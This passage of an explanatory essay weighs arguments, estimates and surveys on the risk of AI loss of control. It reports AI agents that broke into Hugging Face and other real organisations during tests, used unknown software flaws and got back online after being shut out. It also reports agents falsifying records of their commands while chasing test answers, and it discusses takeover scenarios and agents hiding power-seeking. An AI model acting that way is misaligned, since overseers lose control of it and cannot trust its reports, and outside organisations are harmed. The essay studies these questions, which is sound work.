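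Using too few stages can bias the answer upwards, because someone who asks only whether AI will take over can easily forget how many separate things would have to go wrong. Carlsmith also suspected that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is weak evidence that the number of premises makes no difference, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent between versions. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes the earlier premises are true, so any bias comes from the figures people put in.

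Bengio's calculation allows for two routes to disaster. It has four probabilities, all of which assume that no major regulation arrives. P<sub>A</sub> is the chance that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman system at a price a midsize company can afford. P<sub>B</sub> is the chance that someone then tells such a system to do something catastrophic, and P<sub>C</sub> the chance that someone's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P<sub>D</sub> is the chance that existing defences work anyway. The risk is approximately

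P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>)

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Bengio asked readers to supply their own figures. With 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 80% for D, the risk is 3.6%. Leaving out deliberate misuse would reduce it to 2%. Carlsmith's list has no alternatives like B and C, which is another reason to expect a lower figure from it.

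### Why some estimates are so much higher

The number of stages cannot explain the largest disagreement, because Soares used Carlsmith's own three-premise version and got a very different answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought even that was probably too low.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with only this figure changed |
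|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 22% |

Most of the gap comes from the third premise. Soares believes good enough reasoning would give one system a decisive advantage over everybody else. That system might design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once, and it could hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. He also expects this ability to arrive suddenly, because a design that is 90% right may not work at all.

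Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually. He also found it harder to describe a takeover without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking ability. This disagreement is largely about whether people would get useful warnings. They can learn from incidents like those of 2026 if capabilities grow gradually, but they may learn little from them if one system pulls far ahead within weeks. Soares's scenario relies on technology that nobody has built, and Carlsmith compares AI to aeroplanes, which could not improve themselves.

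On the second premise, Soares thinks that making a system defer to people in a deep and lasting way would require understanding its internal workings far better than researchers do now. Carlsmith trusts training and testing more than Soares does, but he too expects complete success to be very difficult.

Several people inside the leading companies have given estimates nearer to Carlsmith's revised figure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to GDN Online,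 he described the risk from existing models as "low", so his estimate is about future systems.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave estimates for shorter periods when he joined the board of its nonprofit that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a risk of 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, which implies that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. His main concern is that AI could soon automate AI research. He thinks the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also worries that companies train agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done.

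Christiano long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He now expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment methods. He is close to MIRI on that point, but his overall estimates of the risk are much lower because he is unsure how soon superintelligence will arrive and thinks developers can still reduce the risk.

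The table compares these estimates with others in two 2026 Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Roman Yampolskiy is an AI safety researcher.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | 4%, then 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year, then three years |
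| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Soares | At least 77% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 |
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Human extinction, if governments do not act aggressively | Not stated |
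| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", without a precise definition | Not stated |

These figures are answers to different questions. Amodei's could include disasters that people cause with AI, while Carlsmith's excludes them. MIRI's applies only if governments fail to act. One person's estimates can also vary. MIRI quotes Hinton giving 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The figures show how worried these people are, but nobody has derived them from a record of similar events.

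### Gradual disempowerment

Most of these estimates concern AI systems that act against people's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no system acted against their wishes. It is the most developed account of this passive loss of control.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People have some direct influence through voting and spending. But institutions also depend on people for labour, and they think this dependence is easy to underestimate because it has always existed. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers. According to their figures, US workers had received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumers accounted for about 70% of spending.

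If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, wages would fall and people would lose much of their influence as customers. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could also lose influence over culture if AI systems produced most of what they read and watched and provided much of their companionship.

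If a bank's staff review every loan its software recommends, a rival could drop the review, decide faster and charge less. The first bank would then have to drop its own review or lose its customers. Voters could demand a law that keeps people in charge, but the companies that profit from automation would have money to spend on lobbying and on changing public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these connections between the economy, politics and culture would make the process hard to stop.

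Loss of control could leave people relatively or absolutely disempowered. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could end in extinction. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent either outcome, because a bank's software, for example, can contribute to both while doing exactly what the bank wants.

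This route does not require hidden goals, instrumental convergence or a sudden jump in capability, which are the most disputed steps of the first argument. It does require AI to replace people in almost every important role, and people to give up their influence while they still have enough of it to object. They could use that influence to tax AI profits and share out the money, which might preserve their incomes but not necessarily their say in decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind two scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

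## The case that loss of control is unlikely or wrongly framed

Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument for serious danger, so a good answer to one may not answer another. Some expect AI to become very capable but think ordinary institutions can keep control of it. Others doubt that today's systems have goals in the sense the argument requires, or that anyone has shown why an agent would want power over people. Critics of the AI companies object separately that calling an AI "rogue" obscures decisions that people made.

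### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential sceptical account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and they exclude military AI.

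Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability, what a system can do, and power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep rising indefinitely. Pessimists expect very capable systems to gain power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining power. For instance, a hospital could let a highly capable program suggest prescriptions without letting it order the drugs.

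"AI as Normal Technology" argues that slow adoption gives people time to work out how to keep AI under control. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up at most 3.5% of work hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

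Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies have ways to control AI besides trusting a model's values or having a person approve every action. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it for odd behaviour, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. It can also give an agent access only to the files its task requires, and make the agent's actions reversible. They expect most businesses to want such controls because unreliable agents cost money. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. They admit that market pressure did not restrain social media companies in the same way, partly because the harm was harder to trace.

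Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because they think the true risk may be zero, and that research could find out. An asteroid called YR4 presented a similar kind of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a system that takes orders too literally in charge of something important. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory.

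They also reject policies that depend on estimates of the risk's probability, because nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model of the risk. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks of any kind through measures such as stronger cyber defences, early warning systems and compulsory incident reporting. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a leak or a flaw in one widely used model could then do more damage.

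Their position has changed little since the July intrusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote lecture given shortly before OpenAI came forward, Narayanan said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, causes a sudden break. He defended the general view in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). It will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. They still expect institutions to slow the effects of AI, but think those institutions need serious reform. They describe alignment as only one defence among many and resilience as the most neglected.

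The July intrusion exposes a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. The 2025 essay had placed the risks mainly in the deployment of AI rather than its development, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face had never adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this point in their May 2026 Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they wrote that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an agent that acts outside its limits.

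This reply rebuts the idea that slow adoption protects people from control incidents, but it doesn't show that an agent could keep the power it gained. OpenAI estimates that its unused monitors would have given warning in time, so the case also supports the claim that ordinary controls work when companies use them. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little harm the agents did. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is no reason to relax. His point is fair if later agents will be more capable, but it doesn't show how well defences will keep up.

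Some of the 2025 essay depended on limits that AI has since passed. Narayanan and Kapoor called unreliability a major barrier to useful agents and thought AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The essay also predicted that AI would far outdo people in relatively few intellectual tasks, but AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The essay's distinction between capability and power still holds. However, people can no longer rely on agents being too error-prone to do much damage, so more now depends on the controls.

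The essay also stops at a world where AI is much more advanced than in 2025 and people supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes next. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI eventually replaces people in much of what they do. The objection matters beyond the choice of word because the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins about where the essay ends.

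### Do current systems have goals?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In talks from 2023 he supported this with a calculation. Suppose a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each word and can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* words is right is then

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

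If a model had a 1% chance of error per word and never corrected itself, a 500-word answer would be right less than 1% of the time. AI has passed this limit too, because newer models check their work and correct mistakes. The agents in the July attack carried on for thousands of actions.

LeCun's other argument is about design and doesn't depend on what language models can do. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the plan that scores best on objectives its designers built in. In later talks he added guardrails, which are further built-in objectives that every plan must satisfy. With such a guardrail, a robot fetching coffee would reject a route that meant knocking somebody over. LeCun also argues that a wish to dominate comes from human evolution and doesn't follow from intelligence.

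Bostrom's argument doesn't assume that AI wants to dominate, since an agent whose goal is to keep supermarket shelves full already has a reason to avoid shutdown. Guardrails are a better answer, but people have to write them correctly. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example of how this can fail, in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. LeCun's design would make it clearer which objectives a system has, but not whether they are the right ones. It also offers no protection from the leading agents, because they still run on language models.

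A related objection is that language models only imitate text. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot that pleads to stay switched on is playing a part it learned from human writing, like an actor pleading for his life on stage. If that is right, the model has no stable goals of its own, and a different prompt could produce a different character. But Shanahan and colleagues also warned that a system playing such a part could do real harm if it had the means.

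Companies now also train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, which goes well beyond imitation. In the July case, agents pursued the answers to a test for days. According to the newsletter Platformer, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that they falsified records of their commands and that some offered to end their own runs early to help the group. So an agent can hold a goal long enough to break into a company. But this doesn't show that it keeps the same goal from one task to the next, which it would need to do to behave well for years while waiting for a chance to take over. The doubt about stable goals therefore still counts against that scenario, but not against control incidents.

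### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence was informal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for simple environments in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or enter a hall with three rooms and stay in any of them. Suppose also that the three rooms and the "off" state have four different rewards, assigned at random. An agent that cares about the long run will choose the option with the highest reward. In 75% of the possible arrangements that is one of the rooms, so the agent avoids switching off.

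Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(*s*) is the reward at *s* itself. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So a state has more power if an agent there can do well under many different rewards. If one state's options include a copy of another's under different labels, the first has at least as much power as the second for most ways of shuffling the rewards.

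Thorstad accepts the proof but not the conclusion people draw from it. He would find money useful for many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The usefulness of power is therefore not enough to support the argument for catastrophe, which also requires that many agents want power badly enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. The theorem concerns agents that keep their options open, which is far less extreme behavior.

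His best objection replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the hall still has three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 77% of the time, so the same kind of counting now suggests that most agents would choose to go there. Someone could reply that a sensible agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as one. But then the number of states would be weak evidence of what agents will do, and the original conclusion depended on that number.

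Thorstad adds that training does not assign goals at random. Someone who helps an old woman across the road does not lack a robber's values by luck, even if they could have committed many crimes. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the importance of power-seeking, also notes that the theorem covers most, but not all, reward functions under certain symmetries, and that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

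Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for most goals. He argues that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a ship gives more power to an agent that wants to explore the sea, while a laboratory gives more to one that wants to cure a disease. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but Tarsney is unsure that aligning such agents will be hard.

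Another reply is that training, though not random, may still favour power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gathering resources often helps an agent do its task, so people may reward it for the result. If they punish only the power-seeking they notice, they could teach the agent to hide it.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish a serious danger, so the argument for danger now has to rest on evidence about what training produces. His reasons for expecting training to go well are weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. From this and similar evidence he concludes that language models are much less likely than simple agents to misread what people want. But an answer in a chat is poor evidence of what an agent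 will do in a long task. OpenAI's agents carried on with the July attack even though one of them had doubted that it was authorised.

### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

Thorstad has also criticised the idea that AI could improve itself at an ever faster rate, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that slow steps such as experiments hold up the rest of the work, and that physical limits eventually matter. Computer chips are a standard example of the first point. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density on the usual schedule took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

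A simple model from growth economics shows what the dispute turns on. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the amount of research effort and β the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is

*g* = *c* × *L* × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *c* is a constant. If AI does the research, *L* may rise in proportion to *A*, and *g* is then proportional to *A*<sup>1−β</sup>. Suppose AI becomes four times as advanced. With β at 0.5, growth becomes twice as fast and keeps accelerating. With β at 1.5, it falls to half its earlier rate.

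AI research could keep accelerating even though ideas get harder to find, because AI could supply far more researchers than chip companies ever hired. But it would have to supply them faster than the problems get harder, and slow experiments could prevent that. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so some acceleration is a realistic prospect, though a temporary speed-up is much less than growth that keeps accelerating.

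Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt confident forecasts that one system will pull far ahead within weeks, as Soares expects. Those reasons do less to weaken Carlsmith's argument, because none of his six premises requires runaway growth. Capable agents could still become hard to control if the process took 20 years instead of 20 days, though people would have more time to respond.

### What the word "rogue" leaves out

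When OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, many outlets used the word "rogue" in their headlines, including The Philadelphia Inquirer in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with that description. He said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". In *Fragments* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler compared the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blamed inadequate controls.

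Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, developed this criticism in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). She argued that OpenAI's description of its own failure advertised its product, since an AI that accidentally hacks a real company sounds impressive. She did not think the company had staged the attack, but she worried that lawmakers would accept its account and regulate the wrong thing. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick preferred independent audits of how companies test models, security standards for those tests, mandatory reporting, and liability for harm to outsiders.

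OpenAI's August review supports much of this, because it shows that several decisions by staff contributed to the breach. Headlines about rogue models omit those decisions, which also matter when a court has to decide who was at fault. A kill switch would probably have added little, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, but it didn't know for days.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and argues in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the important failure was one of alignment, because a model should not attack what it ought to recognise as a real target, even if it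 can.

Anthropic's tests help to separate the two causes. Because of a miscommunication, the company ran models with open internet access 141,006 times, according to Mowshowitz. In three of those runs, a model broke into a real organisation. One model realised what was happening and stopped, but the other two continued, and one of them uploaded a malicious software package that people or systems downloaded 15 times. The models behaved differently even though the company's mistake was the same in every run. The break-in rate of about one in 47,000 runs may understate the problem, because many of the tests may have given a model no reason to go online.

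Klonick concluded that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". That describes Anthropic's mistake better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw, and they got back onto the internet after the company had shut them out. Better containment would have helped, but a company can't rely on containment alone if its agents keep finding ways around it. Klonick is right that "rogue" is a poor explanation of what happened, and her proposals would be useful whether or not models have goals of their own. But her criticism does not show that loss of control is unlikely, because a company's carelessness is one way it could happen.

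## What surveys and forecasts of the risk show

Carlsmith, Soares and most other people who publish estimates of the risk already have firm views about it. Surveys and forecasting panels collect estimates from larger groups. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Skilled forecasters have given figures well below 1% for similar events. Few of these studies cover loss of control directly, and most instead cover deaths or extinction, which people could also cause by using AI as a weapon.

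### The largest survey about extinction

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked about half the respondents to estimate the chance that future AI advances would ever cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly assigned the rest one of two variants of this question. One covered only the next 100 years, and the other covered only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems.

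The median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the other two. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

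The answers varied widely. On the question with no time limit or stated cause, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some respondents gave very high figures. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. News headlines reduced these results to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They left out disempowerment, which people could survive.

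Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very intelligent machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the figure. But it also makes the figure weaker evidence about the risk, because someone who has discussed the subject a few times has little basis for choosing 5% over 0.5%.

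Selection can have a very large effect when people choose to attend an event about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked the audience almost the same question before it began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had reworded the question slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

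More recently, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could hold that policy view without thinking extinction likely.

### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters made predictions and debated them in four stages, according to a post by Hadshar and the Institute. The forecasters included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on questions about politics and world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more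 than 10% of the world's people within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In May and June 2026 it asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, this time under different assumptions about progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers:

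| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2100 and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt new protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

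The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters do not give lower figures for every kind of AI harm. Both groups most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. If such an event happened, they gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031.

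Members of the public gave only a 35% chance of the same event by 2050, although in opinion polls they often sound more worried than experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In that poll, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53% gave the same answer about AI destroying humanity. The two surveys used different samples and asked different questions. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, and the poll's results do not include a deadline.

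A third group of experts gave much higher figures than LEAP for disasters in the next few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, held in late 2025, about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts came from 37 countries and included policy advisers as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For each of 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10%. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

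If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would happen would be

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85%

This is far above the 16% implied by LEAP, even though LEAP's threshold is only 50 deaths. The two results can both be right. The 18 risks overlap, since one cyberattack could also be a misuse of dangerous capabilities, and this would lower the total. The study also counts damage to democracy, which LEAP's question leaves out. But people judging 24 risks separately may also give each a few per cent without checking what their answers add up to.

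Experts assessed 24 risks for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. AI systems pursuing unintended goals were one of these risks, but not among the five that the experts expected to do the most severe harm. The panel thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with them. This opinion about who should prevent harm does not settle who should pay for it.

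The table compares the main figures for the worst outcomes.

| Study | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12%; 2.1% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None, or 100 years | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
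| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% with slow progress; 10% with rapid progress |

A permanent loss of power that left everybody alive would count only in the 2023 survey. A terrorist attack that used AI to kill a billion people would count as a catastrophe in LEAP even if AI systems did exactly what the terrorists asked. So none of these medians is a direct estimate of how likely loss of control is.

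Forecasts also conceal a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Researchers can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report because it had misinterpreted a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgments, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

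### Why forecasters disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The worried group were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The Institute reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and discussed them for weeks, but neither side moved much towards the other. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a test of the limits of collaboration between people who disagree.

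The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

Probability theory shows why a single answer rarely does more. If *p* is the chance that the answer is yes, a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal

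*p* × (estimate if yes) + (1 − *p*) × (estimate if no)

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and thinks a yes to a given question has a 40% chance and would raise that estimate to 26%. A no must then lower it to 16%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% might give a yes only a 10% chance and expect it to raise the estimate fivefold, to 0.6%. The two would still be more than 15 percentage points apart after either answer. For them to agree by 2030, at least one would need to expect some piece of evidence to change their view completely.

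Faster AI progress wouldn't necessarily make the two groups agree either, because both already thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that they also disagreed about the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen, while the worried group thought that creating a more capable kind of agent was reason enough to expect danger.

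This makes it hard to combine the two groups' answers. The midpoint between 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equal steps, is about 1.5%. The choice of average would change the combined estimate more than most of the evidence the groups discussed.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests a simpler explanation: many sceptics do not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that users could always turn off, while those in the other saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced systems. But 77% thought technical researchers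 should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who saw AI as a tool still took the subject seriously.

Instrumental convergence is the argument that many goals give a system reason to avoid shutdown. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

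This weak link may not mean that learning the arguments makes people worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of the respondents did so for a living. Field also gave participants a short text to read, and it had no clear effect on their views. Ignorance of the arguments may still explain why some researchers are unworried, but the sceptics in the Institute's project had weeks to study the case for concern and still rejected it.

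Field's sample is also small. He emailed 1,090 people, about 10% replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme he had attended. The survey is useful for showing which beliefs go together, but not for estimating how many AI experts hold them.

### Records on progress and records on control

Forecasters can check their predictions about AI progress, and many of those predictions have been too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers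 when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

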